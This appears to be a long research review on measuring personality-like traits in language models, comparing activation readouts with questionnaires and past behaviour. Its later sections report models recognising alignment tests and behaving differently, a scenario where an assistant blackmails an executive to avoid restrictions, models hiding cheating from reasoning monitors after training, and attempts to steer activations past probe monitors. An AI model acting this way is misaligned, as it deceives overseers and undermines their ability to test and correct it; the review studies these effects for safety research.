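Comparing a model before and after it becomes an assistant gives another clue. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted trait vectors from 17 stages in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. A model still in pretraining doesn't reliably follow instructions to be evil, so they described a third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm...") and had the model continue the description. They extracted usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished assistant.

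The model first used these directions to represent people like Alex, so they can't originally have been specific to the assistant. The assistant evidently uses them too, since adding them changes its behaviour. Steering towards evil and flattery became less effective after later training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also built evil vectors from dialogue and from narration. The narration vector raised evil scores in dialogue by 25.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the dialogue vector raised them in narration by 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Part of what these vectors capture therefore seems to depend on the kind of text, so researchers measuring an assistant should test the vector in an assistant's replies.

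### Predicting the result from the literature

A model may also score like an anxious person because it has read how anxious people score. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose into the high-anxiety range after a story about a traumatic event, and fell partway back after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) that clinical textbooks and first-person accounts describe this pattern in people, and that a model could reproduce it without any process resembling anxiety.

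One proposed check is whether other models can forecast the result. Researchers first decide how close a forecast must be to count as a match. They then choose at least two forecasting models from developers other than the tested model's, so that a match can't come from shared weights. The forecasters see the story and a description of the questionnaire, and predict one score for a person who has read the story and another for a model. The researchers repeat this with different wordings and compare the forecasts with the real scores from repeated runs. If the forecasts get the direction and approximate size of a change right, the experiment can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text.

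Schulz and Scheuber tried this on the GPT-4 study with three forecasting models from other developers. All three said they didn't know the study, yet predicted both the rise and the fall for a human reader. When the experiment was repeated on four newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast had predicted. The researchers treat this as a reason to investigate what happens inside that model, not as evidence of anxiety.

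A successful forecast doesn't show that the state is absent either, since a model that had it would give the same answers. We can also predict that a frightened person will score high on an anxiety questionnaire, and this doesn't suggest that the person isn't frightened. The method is still useful for identifying experiments that can't decide the question, and there are many of them. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies on text-trained models had used a test to rule out the explanation that the answers came from the model's knowledge of the state.

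They expect measures of a model's internals to be harder to forecast than questionnaire scores, because published text doesn't describe them. This is only partly true of trait readouts. A forecaster could easily guess that a readout called "anxiety" will rise after a story about an ambush, but would have trouble predicting how much.

Forecasting also doesn't work for traits that come from further training, because there is no single story to show the forecaster. For these, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", the original model with the training examples in its prompt. If the told copy's score changes as much as the trained model's, reading about the trait was enough to produce the result.

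### What has to cause the score

Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. This standard is stricter than requiring a high correlation, and it clarifies the IAT dispute. If knowledge of stereotypes is what moves the score, the IAT is a valid measure of that knowledge but not of prejudice. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies the same standard to language models.

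For a model, even the existence of the trait is disputed. On one view, a language model can simulate many characters, and cruelty or warmth belongs to the characters. On the opposite view, a single agent with its own preferences is behind all of them. However, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays. A more modest argument for traits of the model itself is that some tendencies, such as how easily it slips from the assistant into a cruel character, can't belong to any one character.

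Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a position between the two, arguing that some characters are stable enough to recognise across conversations. One is the assistant, and another is the malicious character that can appear across unrelated subjects after developers train a model on something as narrow as insecure code. They also cite Lu and colleagues' finding that four dimensions captured 70% of the variation among 275 roles in one model, which suggests that characters have an orderly internal basis. If they are right, the assistant's cruelty is reasonable to measure even though it is a character's trait.

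A complete recording can't settle whether the trait exists or causes the score, because nothing in it is labelled as the assistant's disposition. If the villain and the cruel adviser produced the same activations, the recording would show the match but not which of them the readout was meant to detect. A disposition also includes what the model would do with prompts nobody has tried, which a recording of past runs doesn't cover.

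Steering alone tests whether the activations affect behaviour. To find out whether the disposition affects the score, researchers have to change the disposition and keep the text the same. They could train one copy of a model to give kind advice and another to give cruel advice, and then take the readout from both at the colon before the reply. Suppose an ordinary question scores 1 in the kind copy and 2 in the cruel one, and a request for a villain's speech scores 8 and 9. The request raises the score by 7 points and the change in disposition raises it by only 1, so the readout mainly reflects the role the model is asked to play.

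Steering can then show how widely a direction applies. If steering away from cruelty changes the advice but leaves the quotation accurate and the villain nasty, the direction is specific to what the assistant recommends. If it also makes the villain polite, the direction represents cruelty in general.

The emotion vectors in Claude appear to be general in this way. Sofroniew and colleagues used them to steer an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional office where the assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions on itself. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. The vectors came from stories about other people, but they changed what the assistant did. So a direction can both represent knowledge of a trait and influence the assistant's own behavior, much as a taste for pickles can be both cultural and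 personal.

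## Does a readout predict behaviour better than asking the model?

A readout that reflects the assistant's own trait should help predict what the assistant will do. But asking the assistant directly might predict it just as well, and requires no access to the activations. For decades, psychologists have compared how well direct and indirect measures predict behaviour, and on most topics the indirect ones have had no clear advantage.

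### The record with people

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) pooled 122 research reports with 14,900 participants. On average, IAT scores correlated at .274 with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Most of the samples also included self-reports, which had a higher average correlation (.361) but varied much more from study to study. Self-reports were less predictive on socially sensitive subjects, where people may adjust their answers. In 32 samples on behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted significantly better than self-reports.

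A 2013 meta-analysis by Oswald and others, which covered only race and ethnicity, was less favourable to the IAT. Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, then collected 217 reports, with 36,071 participants, on behaviour towards many kinds of social groups. They estimated how well each type of measure predicts behaviour with the other held constant, and got standardised coefficients of .14 for implicit measures and .11 for explicit ones. So if two people give the same self-report but their implicit scores differ by one standard deviation, their behaviour should differ by about 0.14 standard deviations.

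Results varied widely around the average. The studies' methods explained the variation, while the social group and the kind of behaviour did not. The correlation was highest when researchers had set out to test the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT, chose attributes that were clear opposites, compared behaviour towards two groups instead of one, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. For example, a test of how strongly people associate themselves with science closely matches their plans to take mathematics classes, but a test of racial attitudes is a poor match for smoking. The 13 studies that did well on all five points had an average correlation of .37, and the six that did badly had an average of .02. Both groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the size of the gap suggests that how well the IAT predicts behaviour depends on how the study is done.

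### The case for asking

Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that asking people is usually the better option. They say researchers often choose implicit measures because they are mistaken about the faults of self-reports, and overlook advantages that no implicit measure can currently match.

Moreau objected in 2025 that stability over time, one of these advantages, matters only for lasting traits, because an unstable score may be a good measure of a passing state. Moreau also suggested that self-reports may miss small changes between situations, and that combining both kinds of measure could separate lasting traits from passing states. Moreau further suggested that comparing their predictions is unfair, because implicit measures usually concern something broad that people can't consciously report.

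In *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*, Corneille and Gawronski (2025) accept the point about passing states, but say they were discussing research that tries to predict one thing from another across time. They add that psychologists already have validated questionnaires for passing states, which they could compare with questionnaires for lasting traits. They see no reason why measuring something broader should be an advantage, and cite evidence that implicit measures don't capture anything unconscious.

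Moreau's point about passing states applies more strongly to models. A readout can give a score at every token, but neither a person nor a model can fill in a questionnaire between words. Researchers can partly solve this by pausing a model's conversation, copying it, and asking the question only in the copy, which leaves the original undisturbed.

### Structural fit

Corneille and Gawronski think implicit measures and self-reports differ in too many ways for a simple comparison to be very informative. They recommend structural fit, an approach that Payne, Burkley and Stokes proposed in 2008. Two measures can disagree because the tasks differ, even if both reflect the same attitude. For example, a questionnaire on race might ask for opinions about social policy, while an indirect test uses photographs of faces.

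Payne and colleagues used an indirect test in which a face appears just before an unfamiliar Chinese character. People judge how pleasant the character is and try to ignore the face, but their reaction to the face tends to affect the judgement. For a direct test in the same format, they kept the faces and characters but told people to judge the faces. The more alike the two tests were in format, the more closely their scores agreed.

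A personality questionnaire and an activation readout from an open conversation have very little structure in common.

| | Questionnaire | Readout | A closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model in general | One reply | The same reply for both |
| Timing | After a question about the trait | While the model discusses something else | Both before and after the question |
| Form of the score | A whole number | An average over many tokens | A rating averaged over the probabilities of all the digits |
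| Amount of evidence | A few dozen items | Any number of replies | The same number of replies |

Martorell and Bianchi found that the timing of a probe reading alone makes a large difference. They recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After every reply, they asked the model in a separate branch of the conversation to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. To avoid rounding, they averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They compared this rating with two probe readings, one averaged over the reply before the question and one taken at the token where the answer begins.

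When the earlier reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the trait. When the later reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 higher. The type of token doesn't explain the difference, because readings at the start of the next ordinary reply had almost no relation to the rating (−0.02 to 0.04).

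A researcher who had only the earlier reading might conclude that the model can't report its own state, even though the question changed the activations after that reading. But closer agreement at the later position doesn't prove that the rating is accurate. The model computes its rating from the activations at that token, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to write. The rating was more closely related to the probe for its own trait than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and trait.

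### Unbiased answers and biased choices

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested whether an indirect measure can predict a model's decisions. On a standard test whose questions lacked the information needed to answer them, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype.

The indirect measure was a word-association task like the one Sun and colleagues used, given to eight models. Suppose a model has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each of 14 words, seven about weddings and seven about offices. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern weddings, plus the share of Ben's that concern offices, minus 1. If the model gives Julia all the wedding words and Ben all the office words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the model ignores the stereotype, the score is about 0. Across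 the eight models, the scores showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

The models then made related decisions, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and whether Julia or Ben should lead one on management. The decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If GPT-4 made biased decisions half the time at a score of 0, it would make them about 73% of the time at a score of 1.

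Bai and colleagues also calculated a score from embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. This score predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the word associations did. They had no access to GPT-4's own vectors and used separate OpenAI models instead, but the word associations were also the better predictor in a further test on an open Llama model. So this evidence suggests that one sample of behaviour predicts other behaviour better than an internal measure does.

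The comparison wasn't quite fair, though. Bai and colleagues designed the decisions to mirror the word associations. GPT-4's associations were also still in the prompt when it made its decision, so it may have stayed consistent with them. An embedding score measures how close words are to one another, which is cruder than a trait direction. Some of the race tests also used the words "black" and "white", and Sun and colleagues found that an aligned Llama model tends to treat these words as colours.

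### Questionnaires and behaviour in models

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, and then tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with good cards earning points and bad ones losing them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after a user disagreed. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and only 52% of those went in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50% by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on the questionnaire but had little consistent effect on how often it gave in to the user.

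Han and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it seems, because they fitted a separate statistical model to each language model, whose runs differed only in temperature, system prompt and random sampling. If one model is always cautious and another is always reckless, a questionnaire might distinguish them perfectly even if its scores are unrelated to the small differences in behaviour between runs of either model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also examined individual models, testing whether each acts on the preferences it agrees with most strongly. It too found an inconsistent relation between agreement and behaviour, which was negative for several traits.

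The questionnaire may also have been too general. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the exact behaviour in the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at .40 on average across three tasks, about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. The best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only .06 to .07.

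The advantage mostly depended on the questionnaire answers still being in the conversation. The table gives the average correlations with behaviour within each model. For the last column, Kocielnik and colleagues compared each model's behaviour in the same conversation as a questionnaire with its behaviour in a fresh one.

| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversation | Behaviour across the two conversations |
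|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to a user | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Bias in word associations | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The questions predicted honesty about as well as other behaviour did, but were much worse at predicting play in the card game. On the bias test, behaviour was almost perfectly repeatable, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to show more of it. Nothing predicted how often a model would give in to a user in a fresh conversation. The last column may underestimate how well earlier behaviour predicts, because the questionnaire probably changed some of that behaviour. In Qwen 235B, the correlation for giving in to a user was −.96, which suggests that the questionnaire had reversed the model's usual pattern.

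Models can sometimes report their own tendencies more accurately than this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose products, such as flats and refrigerators, using randomly assigned weights for features like size and price. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights behind their choices. Untrained models couldn't guess the weights. But the training may have taught the models a fact about their preferences without giving them access to how they decide.

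Asking can also fail completely. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of a Qwen model, each on a different kind of bad advice or unsafe code, and all six became harmful on unrelated subjects too. They then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved and a badly behaved AI system and asked which it resembled. The versions trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice or bad medical advice chose the badly behaved system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the well-behaved one. Yet in ten attempts at each test question, the security-advice version gave at least one harmful response to 97% of the questions, and the legal-advice version to 92%.

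In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found one direction that tracked harmful behaviour and another that tracked the model's assessment of itself. The two were nearly perpendicular in every version of the model. A readout along the first direction might therefore identify a harmful model that describes itself as harmless. The angle alone is weak evidence for this, since random directions are nearly perpendicular too. The more important test would be whether the readout could identify the harmful versions before they produce any harmful text.

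### Scoring behaviour in ordinary work

Comparing predictors also requires a good measure of the behaviour being predicted. Most of the tasks above are short and artificial, so a predictor may do poorly because of the task. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, used records of models doing work such as programming and research. They started with 345,667 published records and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 12 types of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

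Another language model labelled each step of the work, for instance as planning or evaluating. From these labels, Zhao and colleagues calculated 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and they added 107 features of the agents' language. They adjusted every feature for the task and the harness, because a model might plan more only because its harness tells it to. They then kept a feature only if it passed three tests:

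- When they randomly split a model's records on one type of task into halves, the two halves had to agree, with a reliability of at least .70.
- Differences between models on one type of task had to recur on others, with an average correlation of at least .30.
- At least 10% of the remaining variance had to lie between models instead of between records of the same model.

Of the 318 features, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. These formed six broader traits. A model scores high on "planful", for example, if it writes what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

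The traits were almost unrelated to the models' answers on a Big Five questionnaire, with an average absolute correlation of .11. Conscientiousness correlated with planfulness at .12, whereas self-reported traits in people correlate with matching behaviour at about .30. This comparison is between models, so it avoids the problem with Han and colleagues' analysis. But even if all 80 models contributed, a correlation of .12 has a 95% interval from about −.10 to .33, which includes the human figure. The trait labels are also imprecise. "Responsible", which Zhao and colleagues matched with agreeableness, mostly reflects how often a model uses words like "we", "please" and "thanks".

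The method still offers a better criterion than a single game. Nobody designed the work to reveal personality, the scores don't depend on what the model reports about itself, and the three tests remove behaviour that is too unstable to predict. To test a readout, researchers would have to use only models with open weights. They should probably also count actions more than style, since a readout could predict polite wording without revealing much about what an agent does.

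### Predicting what a model will choose

The best evidence that a readout can predict behaviour concerns preferences between tasks. Gilg and colleagues repeatedly gave a model two tasks and let it choose which to do. From the choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model prefers. The probability of choosing task A over task B is

P(A over B) = Φ(utility of A − utility of B)

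where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's is higher by 1, it is about 84%. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of its description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at .87 in Gemma-3-27B and .94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

The probe seems to have learned more than the general rule that models like mathematics and dislike harmful requests, which anyone could apply by reading the task. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the Gemma experiments, the probe reached .82 on subjects left out of its training, compared with .35 for a probe that used a separate text encoder. It also followed changes in preference when the prompt told the model that it loved or hated cheese. The change in the probe's score for tasks about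 cheese correlated at .95 with the change in the model's choices.

These studies also compared the probe with earlier behaviour. Under the new prompts, the model's preferences correlated at only .11 with its usual ones, but at .63 with the probe's predictions. For an "evil" character, the correlations were −.15 and .24. So a readout can predict preferences better than earlier behaviour does when circumstances have changed.

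When the circumstances are the same, earlier behaviour predicts the model's choices better than the probe does. In the earlier account, repeating the whole set of choices gave utilities that correlated with the original ones at .94, compared with .86 for the probe on new tasks. But measuring a task's utility from behaviour took about 15 choices. The probe's advantage is that it needs only one pass through the description, so it can score thousands of tasks that the model has never had to choose between.

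The effect of steering depended on the method. In the earlier account, adding the probe's direction to one task and subtracting it from the other shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even for pairs where the model had been undecided. Gilg and colleagues later steered at layer 23 instead of around layer 31, where the probe reads best, and the chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 1% to 99% as they varied the strength. They found no such effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices even better than Gemma's. A readout can therefore predict choices very well even when researchers can't use it to steer them. Forscher and colleagues similarly suggested that people's associations might help to predict behaviour without causing it.

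Choices between tasks may be unusually easy to predict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried to predict, just before a model began its reasoning, whether it would later write a particular marker. Given a random pair of cases, one with the marker and one without, the best of ten probes ranked them correctly about 66% of the time (the median across four sets of prompts). Four directions taken from elsewhere scored 45% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

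### What a readout adds

None of these studies compares a readout, a questionnaire and earlier behaviour as predictors of the same new behaviour. Gilg and colleagues come closest, but they didn't include a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues used a questionnaire and measured behaviour but didn't take a readout, partly because most of their models were closed.

The missing comparison would test whether a readout improves predictions of a behaviour not used to build the trait direction, such as planning in real programming work. Before observing that behaviour, researchers would collect three measures for each model: its answers to specific questions in a separate conversation, a readout from unrelated conversations, and a record of how it had planned in other work. They would then predict the new behaviour from the answers and the earlier planning, and measure how much adding the readout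 improves the prediction.

The improvement depends on how far the readout overlaps with the other predictors. Leave the questionnaire aside for simplicity, and let *b* be the correlation of earlier behaviour with new behaviour, *a* the correlation of the readout with new behaviour, and *c* the correlation between earlier behaviour and the readout. Together, the two predictors account for this share of the variance in new behaviour:

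*R*² = (*b*² + *a*² − 2*abc*) / (1 − *c*²)

Suppose that earlier behaviour has a correlation of .60 with the new behaviour (*b*) and the readout has a correlation of .50 with it (*a*). Earlier behaviour alone accounts for 36% of the variance in the new behaviour. If the readout has a correlation of .80 with earlier behaviour, the two together account for 36.1%, so the readout adds almost nothing. If that correlation is only .30, they account for 47.3%, and the readout adds 11 percentage points. The readout's correlation with the new behaviour is .50 in both cases, so reporting that figure alone would hide the difference.

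Much of what a readout detects can be found more easily from the text, so researchers should credit the readout only with what it adds to the text. A readout taken while a model writes a rude reply may predict more rudeness, but so would reading the reply. The comparison therefore needs a text-only baseline, like the text classifiers in the studies of slurs and dangerous requests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that even a linear probe on the vectors for the input words, before any further processing by the model, could match the model's own performance on tests of introspection.

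Even a real improvement in prediction can be misleading if the other predictors are noisy. Suppose that a model has a fixed tendency to plan, that researchers can observe the new behaviour without error, and that earlier behaviour and the readout each measure the tendency with a reliability of .50. Then *a* and *b* are both about .71, and *c* is .50. Adding the readout raises *R*² from .50 to .67, even though it measures the same tendency as the earlier behaviour. By the Spearman-Brown formula, doubling the amount of earlier behaviour would also raise *R*² to .67. Researchers therefore have to base each predictor on a similar amount of evidence, or at least report how reliable each one is.

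Adding any predictor to a regression, even random numbers, increases *R*² in the data used to fit it, and the increase tends to be larger when there are fewer models. With 20 models, and two predictors that already account for .40 of the variance, a column of random numbers would add about .035 on average. Researchers should therefore measure the improvement on models they left out of the fitting. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends deciding in advance what counts as one observation. Here, each model should count as one observation, however many times it is run.

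A readout is most likely to improve predictions when questionnaires and earlier behaviour are both weak predictors. Questionnaires are probably weak where developers have trained a model to give acceptable answers, much as people's self-reports are weak on race. Earlier behaviour is weak evidence when the behaviour being predicted is rare, when the circumstances are new, or when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. For an everyday trait like planning, a readout may add little.

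## Can being tested or trained change what a readout shows?

Indirect measures were appealing partly because people seemed unable to fake them. Someone who wants to look conscientious can agree with every flattering statement on a questionnaire, but will find it much harder to work out what to do in a fast sorting task.

### Faking the IAT

In 2004 Steffens asked people to fake their personality on an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and a questionnaire. The IAT was much harder to fake, but people with a little experience of it could shift their scores on it too. Kim had reported in 2003 that people mostly failed to change their IAT scores when they were only asked to, but succeeded when they were also told to respond slowly in the easier pairing. Fiedler and Bluemke found in 2005 that people who had taken the test once could fake it without such advice, and that IAT experts couldn't reliably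 pick out the faked results.

Researchers can detect some faking from unusually slow responses. In 2010, Cvencek, Greenwald and others used slowing in the combined blocks to identify 75% of the participants who had faked when told to.

A test can also change people's responses when they aren't trying to deceive anyone, an effect psychologists call reactivity. In a 2004 study by Frantz and others, White participants who believed the IAT would reveal racism showed a stronger preference for White people than participants without that belief did. Nobody who wanted to look unprejudiced would fake a score in that direction, so the worry about looking racist had apparently affected how the participants did the task.

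### When a model recognises a test

Something like reactivity occurs in language models. If a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, a readout may accurately measure the model's internal state during the test and still be wrong about the model in ordinary use.

OpenAI described how this can develop in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). The study followed the reasoning model o3 through training meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In responses to alignment tests, o3 wrote that it was in such a test 2% of the time at the start of this stage and 20.6% by the end. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 had not started to mention alignment tests everywhere. Recognising a test also changed how often o3 misbehaved.

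The change can be for the worse, because a model can recognise a test but guess wrongly what it rewards. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that a high score on a quiz would prevent its release. Between the end of that training stage and the release of o3, the share of responses that discussed grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share in which the model misbehaved rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, which tempts the model to falsify records, the share that discussed grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about oversight.

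The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes these findings and argues that the similar scores are bad news, because tests probably become more misleading as models improve.

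Suppose two versions of a model both score 60 for deceptiveness in ordinary use and 30 when they recognise a test. If the older version recognises 20% of the tests, its average test score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. If the newer version recognises 80%, its average is 36. The newer version looks much more honest, although the two are equally deceptive in ordinary use.

Running more copies would not correct this. It would only make the estimate of 36 more precise. A restored copy has no memory of earlier tests, but it reads the same prompt as the others. If something in the prompt gives the test away, such as a scenario that is a little too convenient, every copy gets the same clue.

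Counting the model's remarks about tests is an incomplete check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its measure covers only reasoning that the model writes down. It also distinguishes reasoning about grading or monitoring from acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. A model can reason about a test without acting on that reasoning, so even an explicit remark about the test doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

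Activations may be useful here because they can reveal test recognition that a model doesn't mention, as in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers could adapt the mediation test described earlier to check whether this recognition affects a trait score. They would hold the activations along a test-recognition direction at their usual level for ordinary conversation and see whether the deceptiveness readout rises. The result would be hard to interpret if the direction also captured something else, as it might, such as how artificial the prompt is. Still, psychologists can't remove a participant's awareness of a test while leaving everything else about the session the same.

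### Control over activations

More worryingly, a model could change its activations while writing the same words. Researchers have tested this with a task modelled on neurofeedback, in which people see a score computed from their brain activity and learn to raise or lower it.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences about moral and immoral behaviour. Each sentence was labelled 0 or 1 according to where the model's own activations for it fell along a chosen direction. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels. When the model wrote a new sentence, its activations tended to move toward that label. When the researchers supplied the sentence, the effect was much smaller, and close to zero in the early layers. The models could control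 only a small subset of the directions, though larger models tended to have stronger control.

The first of these results may involve no control over activations. A model that has seen which sentences receive a 1 can write a similar one, as could anyone with the same list. Aoki and colleagues raised this objection in 2026 and found no reliable control when they removed the examples and made the models repeat a fixed sentence.

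In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tested the objection directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They told a model to raise or lower a score and showed it the new score after every sentence. The scores came from 42 readouts, most with no obvious connection to the meaning of the text. On the scale they used, 100 points cover nearly the whole range of scores for a reference set of sentences.

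In the first experiment, five models wrote freely. After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three had barely moved theirs. Baldelli and colleagues then had each model write sentences for the others. The writer saw scores computed from another model's activations but had no access to the activations themselves. Models that were good at moving scores moved these about as far as their own, so they had learned, at least in part, which sentences score highly. This resembles faking the IAT, where people change the score by changing what they do. Here, anyone who reads the sentences can see the change.

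The second experiment ruled this out by keeping the sentence the same. It tested ten models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. Because scores can drift during a conversation for other reasons, the researchers also ran sessions that displayed random numbers in place of the real scores. For example, if a model finishes 1.0 point above its random-number sessions when told to raise its score, and 0.8 points below them when told to lower it, the control effect is the difference, 1.8 points. The largest effect, in Qwen3.5-27B, was this size. Two other models had effects of 1.1 and 0.4 points, and the remaining seven stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

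Baldelli and colleagues also repeated the test with eight models and six monitors, which are probes trained to detect things such as deception or immoral actions. The fixed sentences were ones the monitors had flagged. On average across the monitors, no model lowered its score as instructed, and one raised it by about a point. Letting the models reason before each sentence didn't give them lasting control either.

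An effect of two points is tiny compared with other sources of error. In the same sessions, the monitors' scores for an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. For anyone using such a monitor today, the length of the conversation is a much bigger concern than deliberate control. But the largest model in the study had only 32 billion parameters, and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out that more capable models would control the scores better. Their sessions also involved no training, so the models could learn only from the conversation.

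The direction of the effect may matter more than its size. Baldelli and colleagues mention another 2026 study by Kowalski and others, in which models copied a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated concept or trying not to. Thinking about the concept made it easier to detect in the activations. When the models tried not to think about it, it was as hard to detect as if nobody had mentioned it, but no harder. If traits work the same way, a model could inflate a readout of altruism more easily than it could suppress a readout of deceptiveness. Neither study measured traits such as altruism, so this is only a guess.

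### Training against the measure

Training can change a model far more than a conversation can, because it alters the weights. Ji-An and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Baker and others trained an OpenAI reasoning model to satisfy a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model kept cheating at its tasks but learned to hide its intention to cheat when it wrote out its reasoning. Someone who judged the model by that reasoning would have concluded that the training was working. Baker and others therefore recommend against strong training pressure on written reasoning.

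This study covers only written reasoning. The same thing could happen to an activation readout, though this is an inference. A simple example shows why it might. Suppose a model's deceptive behaviour depends on the sum of two coordinates of an activation, and the readout uses only the first. Before training, a typical deceptive response has the activation (4, 0), so the readout and the sum are both 4. Developers then add a penalty for a high readout, while the rest of the training still rewards whatever the deception achieves. An activation of (0, 4) avoids the penalty and keeps the reward, because the readout drops to 0 but the sum stays at 4, leaving the model exactly as deceptive as before.

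In this example, the model does not need to recognise a monitor or intend to escape one. Training favours any change that lowers the penalty without reducing reward elsewhere, and giving up the deception would reduce reward. The readout stopped being a good measure once training targeted it. It would still be perfectly repeatable, so checking its reliability would not reveal the problem.

A 2025 study by McGuinness and others, cited by Baldelli and colleagues, provides some direct evidence. After being trained to conceal harmless concepts from activation monitors, a model could also evade monitors it had not encountered during training. OpenAI warns that training against written reasoning or probes may make a model better at avoiding detection.

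A readout can lose some of its value even if developers never train on it. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, measures the deceptiveness of each, and releases the one with the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the lowest will be about 31 on average. But if the readout has a reliability of .50 across fresh prompts, half of that apparent advantage is luck, and the chosen version should score about 41 when measured again. The original score therefore understates the chosen version's deceptiveness, and repeated rounds of selection start to resemble training.

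People don't face anything quite like this. Some of the treatments that Forscher and colleagues reviewed may have changed only how participants took the test, but none could alter a participant's brain specifically to lower the score.

### Safeguards

Psychologists reduce faking and reactivity by hiding a study's purpose or by observing people who don't know they are being studied. Unannounced measurement suits activation readouts better than the IAT. People taking an IAT have to sort words on a screen, but a readout needs only the text a model is already processing, so developers can compute one during ordinary work without adding anything to the prompt.

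Models seem to reason about tests less often in ordinary use. In two samples, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of its staff's conversations with the coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The samples came from different models. The true rates may be higher, because reviewers could count only what the models wrote.

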